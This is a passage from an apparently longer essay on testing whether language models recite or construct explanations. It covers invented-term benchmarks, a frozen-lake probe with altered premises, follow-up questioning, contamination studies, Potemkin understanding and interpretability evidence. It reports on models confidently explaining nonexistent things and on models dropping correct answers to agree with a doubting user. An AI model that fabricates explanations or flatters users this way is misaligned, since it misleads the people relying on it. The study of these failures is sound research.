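In the *story* tasks, the researchers compared three requests. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same but also listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. The third described those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third requests should produce about the same number of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs after the second request and 57% after the third. The base Llama model showed no reliable difference between these two requests.

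In the *double verb* tasks, a model had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark the added verb with the ending "-qw". The models tended to add verbs similar in meaning to the main verbs. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated, all the models chose less similar verbs, even though neighbouring verbs in English tend to be related.

The *translation* tasks had specific correct answers. In one, "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" marked the past, present and future in one language, while "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw" marked them in the other. A model that copied the endings would change the tense of every sentence. This was one of about 15 rules the model had to apply together. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. A harder version used mostly digits and punctuation marks, so that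 the answer shared no characters with the question. Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

To check whether the models could have seen the tasks before, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their questions and answers. They found only one of the strings, which appeared a few times in unrelated contexts. They also used infini-gram to find the word that most often follows the text of the translation questions in those collections. In 11 of 12 cases, that word was not part of the correct answer.

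These checks make recitation very unlikely, but they have the usual limits of an exact search, and GPT-4o's training text isn't public. The task itself is better evidence, because a model could hardly produce a correct translation under 15 unusual rules by reciting a passage from its training text.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models *can* follow an instruction's meaning even when it conflicts with familiar word patterns. A few clear cases are enough to support this, because the view being tested implies there should be none. The exact translations are clear cases, but the other results are weaker evidence, since it is easy to do better than a random string and the three story requests also differed in other ways.

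The study doesn't show how often models work this way, what happens inside them when they do, or whether they do it when a familiar answer is available. The researchers also say they have not demonstrated reasoning. Their tasks require a model to apply rules, not to explain why anything happens.

### Explaining things that do not exist

A model can also construct an explanation that it should not have given. Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 names for nonexistent things in *PHANTOMBENCH* and asked models about them.

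They invented technical terms by splicing real words and swapping the results into real terms. For example, they spliced "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they combined a common pattern with a less common word or phrase, such as "Battle for" with "Wagner". They then searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded every name that appeared in it.

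Some questions were about whether the thing existed. Others assumed it did and were about what it meant, when it originated or where it was discovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer by whether the model had declined to give the information, for instance by expressing doubt. Any other answer counted as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates for invented terms, in percent, for some of the models.

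| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely claimed that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it explained about a third of the invented terms. Larger models did not always explain fewer of them. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters explained 51%, almost twice as many as the version with 8 billion. Some models that explained few invented terms were also more likely to decline questions about common, real things, so part of their success may come from general caution. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Jung and Gonen note that chatbots with web search often do better because they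 find no pages about the term.

Some answers that count as hallucinations are reasonable guesses. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the term would probably guess that it means skin inflammation caused by the drug. A model that stated this as fact would count as hallucinating. It would be wrong to present the condition as established, but its interpretation of the name would be sensible. It would have no such basis for giving a date of discovery.

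In 2025, people found that if they typed a made-up saying into Google and asked for its meaning, the AI summary above the search results would often explain it as if it were a real idiom. For example, it explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't trick the same person a second time.

The model can't have copied that explanation whole, because nobody had explained the saying before. But the lesson is familiar from "Fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me," and the word "twice" may have been enough to prompt the model to produce it. If so, the model recited the lesson and constructed only its connection with the badger. Chatbots that repeated claims about bixonimania, an invented disease, were in a different position because papers and blog posts about it had been published.

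These cases show that a model can construct an explanation without knowing anything about the thing it explains, so a constructed explanation is not necessarily better than a recited one. We might admire a model that worked out the answer about the frozen lake, but when a disease is made up, a patient would be much safer with a model that could only repeat what it had read.

The rates at which models explain invented terms also limit what we can infer when a model explains a rare but real term. Gemma 3 12B explained 87.3% of the invented terms. If it treats real terms it has never seen the same way, its explanation of a rare term is evidence that it has read about the term with a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.873, or about 1.15. For Qwen 3 8B, the limit would be about 11. The assumption is reasonable, since Jung and Gonen found that the models' rates of declining to answer about invented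 things correlated strongly with their rates for rare real things (0.755) and only weakly with those for common things (0.322).

### A lake of vorrel

Invented words remove familiar associations only if the model doesn't put them back. When the models in Jung and Gonen's study declined to answer, they sometimes treated the name as a typo and described a real thing instead, or broke the name into parts and guessed from those. A model can do the same with a disguised version of the frozen lake:

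> Vorrel is a liquid that fills deep basins on a distant planet. It is densest at 60 degrees on the local scale and freezes at 50 degrees. Solid vorrel, called tesk, is less dense than the liquid at any temperature. A basin of vorrel is at 80 degrees when a long spell of cold air begins to cool it from above. Where does tesk first form, and why?

The correct answer is "at the surface", for the same reason that ice forms at the surface of a lake. A model could work this out from the description. It could also recognize vorrel as water, tesk as ice, 60 degrees as 4°C and 50 degrees as 0°C, then recite the explanation of the frozen lake and substitute the invented terms.

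To recognize the match between vorrel and water, the model has to notice that the two descriptions have the same structure although they share few distinctive words. A correct answer is therefore good evidence against verbatim copying, but much weaker evidence against recitation in paraphrase. A physicist would probably use the likeness too, thinking of water at once and then checking that vorrel has the properties the explanation depends on.

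A tester can look for details that belong to water and not to vorrel. For example, the tester can ask why tesk is less dense than the liquid. The description doesn't give a reason, so a careful model should answer that the description doesn't explain it. Ice is less dense than water because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open arrangement. If a model gives this reason for tesk, it has mapped vorrel back to water and added a fact that may not apply. A mention of fish surviving the winter would be a similar sign.

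The absence of such details proves little, because a model may map vorrel to water and then remove everything that doesn't fit. A stronger test combines invented words with a changed premise. The altered lake had a solid of in-between density, which sank partway and melted. The same physics works for vorrel if its density at temperature *T* is

density of the liquid = 1 − 0.001 × ((*T* − 60) / 10)<sup>2</sup>

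and tesk has a density of 0.9995. The first tesk then sinks until it reaches liquid at about 53 degrees, where it melts. The tester would ask where the first solid goes in four versions of the question:

| | Solid less dense than all the liquid | Solid of in-between density |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid called water | The familiar explanation works | The familiar explanation fails, and the name suggests it |
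| Liquid called vorrel | The familiar explanation works if the model maps vorrel to water | The familiar explanation fails, and the name doesn't suggest it |

If a model gets only the top right version wrong, the name "water" probably misled it, much as knowledge of whales can mislead it about a syllogism. If it describes a floating lid in both versions on the right, it may have mapped vorrel back to water, or it may be unable to do the physics. The problem of the pellet in layered liquid would help tell these apart.

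If a model gets both versions about vorrel wrong and both about water right, the unfamiliar words may be the problem. Models split rare words into more tokens than common ones, and Zimmerman and colleagues found tentative signs that the tasks whose answers broke into the most tokens were also among the hardest. The tester could try again with short, ordinary names that have nothing to do with water, such as "Liquid A" and "Solid A". If the errors disappear, the strange words caused them, and the model did not depend on facts it had learned about lakes.

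## Asking follow-up questions about the explanation

A tester can also ask the ordinary question, without altered premises or invented words, and then keep asking about the answer. In this method, called *follow-up probing*, each new question depends on the model's last answer.

A stored passage about the frozen lake answers only the questions its writer thought of. Someone who understands the explanation can answer many more, such as those about deeper lakes, saltier lakes or a sudden thaw, because the answers follow from the same few facts.

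Follow-up questions have to depend on the model's earlier answers, because a fixed list of questions risks what Shieber calls a cooked demo. If every answer raises ten new questions that make sense only after that answer, there are 10,000 possible fifth questions, and no web page covers more than a handful of them.

### Information, explanation and what would be different

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes three levels of question for measuring how well a person or machine understands something. The lake questions here are new examples.

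| Level | What it requires | A question about the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Finding the relevant facts | At what temperature is fresh water densest? |
| Explanation | Arranging the facts so that they explain something | Why does the ice form at the surface? |
| What would be different | Using the explanation when circumstances change | What if the frost ended when the whole lake was at 6°C? |

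Each level requires more than the one before. A pupil can know the figure of 4°C without knowing how it relates to ice. Another can repeat the whole explanation and still not see that a lake at 6°C has no colder layer on top yet, because the turnover hasn't finished.

A reviewer suggested to Barman and colleagues that the third level, what-if questions, is enough by itself. Barman and colleagues accept that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions. They keep the lower levels because an agent that fails the third may still have some understanding, and a tester will want to know how much.

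Theirs is an ability-based account of understanding, and at the first level they don't mind whether an agent gets its facts from memory or from the internet. A high score would therefore not show that a model constructed its explanation. They do suggest a guard against memorized answers, which is to ask why-questions with unusual contrasts. "Why does the lake freeze at the surface?" has thousands of published answers. "Why did the shallow bay freeze before the middle of the lake?" probably has far fewer. (There is less water under the surface of the bay, so it finishes cooling to 4°C sooner.)

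They also separate what-if questions that change a quantity from those that bring in something from outside. For a weight on a spring, a tester could ask what a stiffer spring would do, or what would happen if the spring broke. For the lake, the tester might ask about doubling the depth or pumping bubbles up from the bottom.

How many of these questions a model should be able to answer depends on the purpose. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) applies what-if questions to technology and points out that a taxi driver can understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. A tester should therefore choose the range of what-if questions before seeing any answers, because otherwise the tester can always find one more question that the model gets wrong.

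### Questioning a model about the frozen lake

Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, describes a chatbot that questions physics students without teaching them anything. It asks a student to commit to a prediction, explain it without physics vocabulary, and defend it when one thing about the situation changes. Those three steps, with two more, make a usable procedure for questioning a language model:

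1. *Commit to a claim.* "A deep freshwater lake is at 10°C throughout when a long, windless frost begins. How warm is the water at the bottom when the first ice appears?" The answer is about 4°C. Cho insists on a definite prediction because students otherwise list several possibilities, and then there is no claim to test.
2. *Restate it without technical terms.* The model has to do without words such as "density" and "convection". A good answer is that water shrinks as it cools, but only up to a point, after which it swells, so the coldest water is lighter for its size and stays on top.
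3. *Apply it to a new case.* "Now suppose the lake is as salty as the sea. How warm is the water at the bottom when the first ice appears?" The answer is about −1.9°C.
4. *Say what would change the outcome.* "What one change would leave the bottom of the salty lake warmer when the ice appears?" Removing most of the salt would do it. So would a layer of fresh water on top, which would float there and freeze before the water below had cooled.
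5. *Find the error in a rival explanation.* "Somebody claims that the sea freezes at the top because its salt sinks and leaves fresh water at the surface. Is that right?" It isn't, because dissolved salt doesn't settle out of still water. Ice does push salt out as it forms, but that can't explain the first ice.

The second step is probably much less useful with models than with students. A student who has copied an answer may be unable to put it in everyday words, but models are well practiced at simple rewording. They can still make mistakes when restating, though. In the imaginary world where force produces speed, Claude failed two of Zhang's trials because it dropped or distorted a correct rule when rewriting its rules for someone else to use.

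In the fifth step, the tester should sometimes offer a correct explanation, because otherwise the model could pass by always objecting. Asking the model to look for mistakes in its own explanation is not a good substitute, since the models in Zhang's trials usually missed their own mistakes.

The third step depends on how salt affects water. Salt lowers both the freezing point and the temperature at which water is densest, but it lowers the second much faster. For *S* grams of salt per kilogram of water, and in degrees Celsius, the approximate values are

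densest at 4 − 0.215 × *S*, freezes at −0.054 × *S*.

The two temperatures meet at about 25 grams.

| Salt (g per kg) | Densest at | Freezes at | Bottom of the lake when ice first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4°C | 0°C | About 4°C |
| 10 | 1.9°C | −0.5°C | About 1.9°C |
| 35, like the sea | −3.5°C, below its freezing point | −1.9°C | About −1.9°C |

With 35 grams of salt, water keeps getting denser until it reaches its freezing point, so the turnover continues until the whole lake is about to freeze. (In the real ocean, the turnover seldom reaches the bottom because the deeper water is usually saltier and therefore denser.) Ice still forms at the surface because the water loses heat there and ice floats.

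"Would a salty lake also freeze from the top?" is a poor follow-up question because a model that recited the freshwater explanation would answer yes and be right. Asking for the temperature at the bottom is better, because the familiar freshwater figure of 4°C is wrong for a salty lake.

But the correct answer about seawater is in textbooks too. Oceanography courses routinely teach that the sea has no 4°C layer, often with the 25-gram limit. A model could therefore recite both the lake and sea explanations and seem to have applied the first to a new case.

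After the model has answered about the sea, a tester can ask about a lake that is saltier than fresh water but less salty than the sea, with 10 grams of salt, for example. If the model has only learned that salty water gets denser until it freezes, it will put the bottom of this lake at −0.5°C. Getting the correct figure, about 1.9°C, requires comparing the temperature at which the water is densest with its freezing point. A correct answer still isn't proof that the model constructed its explanation, because books about the Baltic, much of which is about this salty or less, explain the principle. The tester can go on to ask about 17 grams or 23.

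### KIEval's interviewer

Testers can also have a language model ask the questions. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early example. It starts with a benchmark question and assigns three roles. The *candidate* is the model under test. The *interactor* reads the candidate's answer and asks about the knowledge behind it, for up to five rounds. The *evaluator* marks every reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end the conversation early if a reply is very bad. GPT-4 played both the interactor and the evaluator.

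To test whether conversation exposes memorized answers, Yu and colleagues contaminated two versions of Llama 2 7B with the test questions and answers from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They added this material to one version's pretraining text and to the other's fine-tuning examples. A third version had the same conversational training but no test questions. The table also includes the chat version that Meta, Llama's developer, released. ARC-Challenge accuracy is in percent, and the conversation scores are out of 100.

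| Model | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Conversation: overall | Conversation: accuracy | Conversation: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 52.8 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 84.4 |
| Test questions in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 |
| Test questions in pretraining | 76.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 65.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 90.1 |

Contamination raised the benchmark score by up to 24 points, but the contaminated models did worse in conversation. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized answers without gaining knowledge they could use elsewhere. A membership inference test on the same models detected the contamination in pretraining but not in fine-tuning, so the conversations revealed something the test missed.

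However, the results don't show that a low conversation score means recitation. The extra training seems to have made the contaminated models worse at conversation in general, since their relevance fell further than their accuracy and they tended to wander off topic or repeat themselves. Meta's version had only slightly higher benchmark accuracy than the uncontaminated one but did much better in conversation, presumably because Meta had trained it better for that. A low conversation score is more suspicious when the benchmark score is high. Yu and colleagues noticed this in Yi-6B, which got 71.5% on a Chinese exam benchmark where GPT-3.5 got 50.8%, but scored only 55.6 in conversation, compared with 83.3 for GPT-3.5. They suggested contamination as a possible explanation but couldn't confirm it.

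The scoring formula also isn't ideal for detecting recitation. The evaluator's marks *s*<sub>*i*</sub> for the *n* rounds combine as

score = Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, with *w*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>−*i*/*n*</sup>,

so in a conversation of five rounds the first reply counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. The later questions are the ones furthest from the benchmark answer that the model may have memorized, and they count least.

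All these models are now long out of date, but researchers still use the division into interviewer, candidate and judge.

### Potemkin understanding

A model can give a correct definition and then fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. In its main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers named such failures after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

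Mancoridis and colleagues start their argument from exams. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. The researchers call a minimal set of questions that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept a *keystone*.

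"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* also agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if its *f* agrees with *f*\* on *S* but not everywhere. If models can have Potemkin understanding, passing an exam written for people doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

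The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether something was an example (*classify*), producing an example under stated constraints (*generate*), and changing a text so that it became or stopped being an example (*edit*).

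Potemkin rate = wrong answers / all answers, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, they doubled this figure so a model that guesses has a rate of 1. The table gives both the original and doubled figures.

| Model | Classify, as published | Classify, share wrong | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
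| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Critics object that the doubling inflates the numbers. A reader could take a rate of 0.55 to mean that the models misjudged more than half of the examples, when they misjudged 27.5%. The scaling reflects the fact that this error rate is a worse result on yes-or-no questions than on open ones, but the plain error rate is easier to understand. The objection applies only to classification. The paper describes the rates for generating and editing as ordinary error rates, so the models got about 40% of those tasks wrong.

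A more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then fail to find an example. A correct definition is therefore doubtful evidence of understanding even in people. Some of the labels may also be debatable. The psychological examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioral scientists decided which biases the posts showed, so a model that reasonably disagreed with them would be marked wrong.

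The researchers tested a stricter keystone that required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it got ten more questions right. Longer keystones improved the results only modestly. But the scoring was all-or-nothing, as in ABench-Physics, so a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

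The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or no consistent idea. They asked each model for an example or a non-example, then asked it in a separate session which of the two it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini only 1.5% (the published scores are double these rates).

In a last test, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers. A model might pass such a test by approving everything, so the researchers also had it write slightly wrong answers, which it should reject. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time across all the models. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't count cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves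 it. It may not be a lower bound on misunderstanding of the *concept*, though. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. It could have rejected the answer because it miscounted a generation, not because it misunderstood what a third cousin is.

o3-mini contradicted itself far less than GPT-4o did in the previous test, but it graded its answers worse, with about 33% wrong compared with 23%. Nobody seems to have published a retest on newer models. Today's leading models would probably do better at rhymes and game theory, but these results don't show by how much.

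### What a failed follow-up means

If a model had merely recited its definition of ABAB, it would probably have trouble writing the poem. But a model that understands the scheme could also fail, for instance because it writes one token at a time and can't easily go back to fix a line that ends in a word with no good rhyme.

Researchers disagree about how to describe such failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them among the signs of shallow understanding and compares them to a gap between knowing and doing. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) instead argues that a model's abilities are less tightly connected than a person's. A person who can do a task can usually also explain it, predict what will happen, find errors and reason about what would have been different, but a model that can do one of these things may not be able to do the others. An earlier result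 reported in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* fits this view: GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text and images. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, calls this a paradox because people need to understand something before they can write it correctly.

If a model's ability to explain something is only loosely connected to its ability to apply it, failing a follow-up question is weaker evidence of recitation in a model than in a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who recited the lake explanation fail the seawater question 60% of the time, and people who worked it out fail 6% of the time. A person's failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1, which cuts the odds that they worked it out to a tenth of what they were. If models that recited the explanation also fail 60%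 of the time, but models that worked it out fail 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and a failure lowers the odds by only a third.

The five steps of the lake procedure also test different abilities, so a tester should report the result of each step separately. A model that passes every step except finding the error in the rival explanation has a different weakness from one that can't account for the effect of salt.

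### Questions that give away the answer

A tester who asks "Doesn't salt lower the temperature at which water is densest?" has given the model most of the answer about seawater. Even a series of neutral questions can lead a model to an explanation it would not have produced alone.

Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, ran into this problem with a chatbot that examines university students. They had tried to prevent it by dividing the work between two models. A hidden evaluator has the marking criteria and advises an interviewer, which talks to the student but has no access to the reference answers. Students get full credit only for points they raise themselves, and less if the interviewer has to draw a point out with specific questions.

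The leaks continued anyway. The evaluator gave its top grade to 20 of 40 student conversations. Another model graded the finished transcripts without seeing those grades and gave the top grade to only 2. The original model was also much stricter when it graded whole transcripts afterward, so the leniency came from grading during the conversation. Challen and Zilles then had a model play a student who knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. The evaluator let technical terms slip into its advice to the interviewer and then gave this student the top grade. A later grading of the full transcript was two grades lower.

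These results support a test of recitation in which the questioner does not see the answers and a separate judge reads the whole transcript at the end. The judge should mark which parts of the explanation first appeared in a question.

A tester could also measure leakage directly by giving the follow-up questions about the invented liquid vorrel to a model that has never seen the description of vorrel. If that model answers better than chance, the questions must contain clues to the answers. Challen and Zilles took a similar approach when they needed simulated students who really knew nothing about a subject. A model playing an ignorant student already knew about the Turing test, so they invented a subject, the "Korvath Procedure", and told each simulated student only what it was supposed to know.

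### Giving way to pressure

A model may drop a correct explanation because the tester seems to doubt it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which can reward agreement, so asking "Are you sure?" may be enough to make the model apologize and give a worse answer. A model that backs down this way could still have constructed its first explanation.

Cho's chatbot checks whether students abandon a correct idea when one feature of the situation changes, a related weakness he calls *caving*. In one simulated conversation, a student correctly answers that nothing needs to push a passenger forward on a bus moving at a steady speed. The chatbot then asks about the same bus with a floor as slippery as ice. The student decides that the passenger would slide backward and concludes that the floor must have been pushing the passenger all along.

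In that question, the chatbot quotes the student's words and changes one thing, without offering a rival answer or expressing doubt. It does this after both right and wrong answers, so the question doesn't reveal whether the student was right. This makes it more likely that a change of mind comes from the student's own reasoning.

It was hard to stop the chatbot from revealing whether an answer was right. Praise, a longer reply or a quicker move to the next question can all show that it was. When Cho gave the chatbot a list of praise phrases to avoid, it praised students more. It worked better to give the chatbot the principle that nobody should be able to tell from its reply whether an answer was right. After this change, the chatbot gave no praise in 16 replies during a test designed to draw it out.

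No real student has used the chatbot. Cho wrote the simulated students and the scoring rules himself, and the same family of models played both sides, so his results show that the design is workable but not that caving measures fragile understanding. With a language model as the examinee, the tester can at least check how much of the effect is politeness. One way is to challenge right and wrong answers in exactly the same words and calculate

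response to reasons = share of wrong answers the model changes − share of right answers the model changes.

A model that changes 60% of its wrong answers and 55% of its right ones when challenged is mostly responding to the challenge. If it changes 60% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones, it is probably reconsidering the physics. A tester can also present the rival explanation in a new session as something a stranger wrote, so that the model's reply isn't affected by its earlier answer or by pressure to agree with the user.

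### Follow-up answers from the same sources

The seawater answer shows that a model can recite its way through several rounds, especially if one textbook chapter covers them all.

When the training text is public, a tester can search it for the content of every follow-up answer, not only the first. When it isn't, the tester can make a stored answer less likely by choosing a number on the spot, as with 10 grams of salt. The tester can also make the follow-up depend on an arbitrary detail of the model's reply. If the model compares the cold top layer to cream on milk, the tester can ask at what point in the autumn the comparison starts to be true. (It starts when the surface cools below 4°C, because until then the colder water sinks.) Few pages will contain that comparison, let alone discuss its limits.

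Still, as with the altered lake, a correct answer to a new follow-up question is weaker evidence about how the model produced its original explanation.

### Judges that reward fluency

When another model grades the answers, a fluent reply may get more credit than it deserves. Three of the five qualities KIEval's evaluator scores are relevance, coherence and conciseness, and a wrong reply can have all three. KIEval's overall scores correlated well with those of three human experts (0.81), but fluent writing may have impressed the experts too. Yu and colleagues warn that model judges can be biased and may be unreliable on hard questions or when assessing a stronger model. As a partial safeguard, they used only benchmark questions that the judge could answer correctly.

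The result can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Cho ran an early version of his chatbot on two models, with a simulated student who pasted in answers from elsewhere. In a single round, GPT 5.4 gave this student 1 point out of 6, while Claude 5 Sonnet gave 4 points and a bonus point.

The safer questions have answers that the judge can check against a fixed key, such as the temperature at the bottom of the lake. For open questions, the tester can list in advance the links that a good answer must contain, use judges from different developers, and have a person mark a sample of the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

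The tester should also check the judge by mixing answers of known quality in with the real ones. One might read, "Because fresh water attains its maximum density at 4°C, the depths of a salt lake remain at that temperature throughout the winter," and another, "salty one gets heavier and heavier till it freezes so the bottom ends up freezing cold too, not 4." The second is right, so a judge that prefers the first should not be used to grade the real answers.

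## Looking inside the model for recall or computation

Researchers with access to a model's weights can directly study how it produces an explanation by examining the numbers inside it as it answers. They first have to decide what recall and computation would look like in those numbers.

### One shared cause or many stored items

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a criterion for when a neural network knows a rule that nobody wrote into it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this criterion to language models.

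Her example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Two such networks could always give the same answers but reach them differently. In the first, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" through the same internal structure, which Davies calls a *causal common factor*. In the second, each sentence has its own path to a stored answer. Only the first network has what Davies calls *tacit knowledge* that the tower is in Paris.

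An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by changing something inside each one. Changing the common factor in the first network so that it leads to "Berlin" changes the answer for every sentence about the tower and for none about the Brandenburg Gate. In the second network, a change to one path affects only one sentence.

Davies also required sentences with the same meaning to share some property that sends them to the same factor. He thought neural networks would fail this requirement because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. Budding argues that similar representations are enough, and that language models have them.

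Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in the language model GPT-J, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An edit based on one sentence usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts alone. She considers this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always work as intended, and other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located where the model stores a fact.

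Davies's criterion can rule out a separate stored answer for every wording of a question, but not recitation in paraphrase. A model memorizes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and it could likewise store one explanation of the frozen lake and use it however the user words the question. To be evidence of construction, the common factor would have to contribute to explanations of *different* things. If changing how a model represents "less dense" altered its explanations of ice on a lake, smoke under a ceiling and oil on vinegar, the three explanations would share more than a stored text about lakes.

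### A network that stopped memorizing

The clearest example of a common factor that performs a calculation comes from a tiny network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The network was trained to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 is one full turn plus 13.

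The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, as we would expect if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number *n* into an angle of 360° × *n* / 113 and to add angles with the standard formula

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

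and its counterpart for sines. On a single circle, 12 and 14 score almost as high as the correct answer, 13. The network therefore does the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and combines the scores.

At several points in training, the researchers tested the network with this circuit disabled, then tested the circuit alone with everything else disabled. The circuit had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorized answers, so for a while the network contained both the answers and a method for working them out.

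### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Tracing steps inside a commercial chatbot's model is much harder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

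The researchers trained a more readable *replacement model* to imitate Claude's internal processing. It has 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to recognizable concepts such as Texas. They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the answer. In the graph, the features for Dallas activate those for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

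The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself:

| Change inside Claude | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Claude gives an answer that isn't a capital |
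| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, researchers took the California features from the same question about Oakland and inserted them while Claude processed the question about Dallas. Claude's answer changed to Sacramento, the capital of California, although the question still mentioned Dallas.

If Claude had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, the graph would show a direct connection that bypassed Texas, and replacing Texas with California would leave the answer unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues found both a direct route and one through Texas. The swap changed the answer, so the route through Texas can determine it, but this doesn't show how much the direct route contributed before the swap.

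Claude also recalled a fact at each of the two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the state's capital. It computed only the connection between these facts, which is closer to recombining them than to deriving an explanation from basic principles.

Models often fail to make such connections, even when they can recall each fact separately. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* presents evidence that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer a two-step question without writing out the steps. This is probably because a model's layers run in a fixed order. If the layer that holds the capital of Texas comes before the layer that identifies the state, the model needs another copy of the fact in a later layer. Writing "Dallas is in Texas" first avoids the problem, because the model can then run through its layers again with the state already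 identified.

Memorizing facts more thoroughly can also make it easier for a model to construct an answer. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), more practice at memorizing the first of two linked facts raised accuracy from 14% to 36% on questions that combined the two, although no training example contained both ends of the link.

### Memorized answers that depend on a computation

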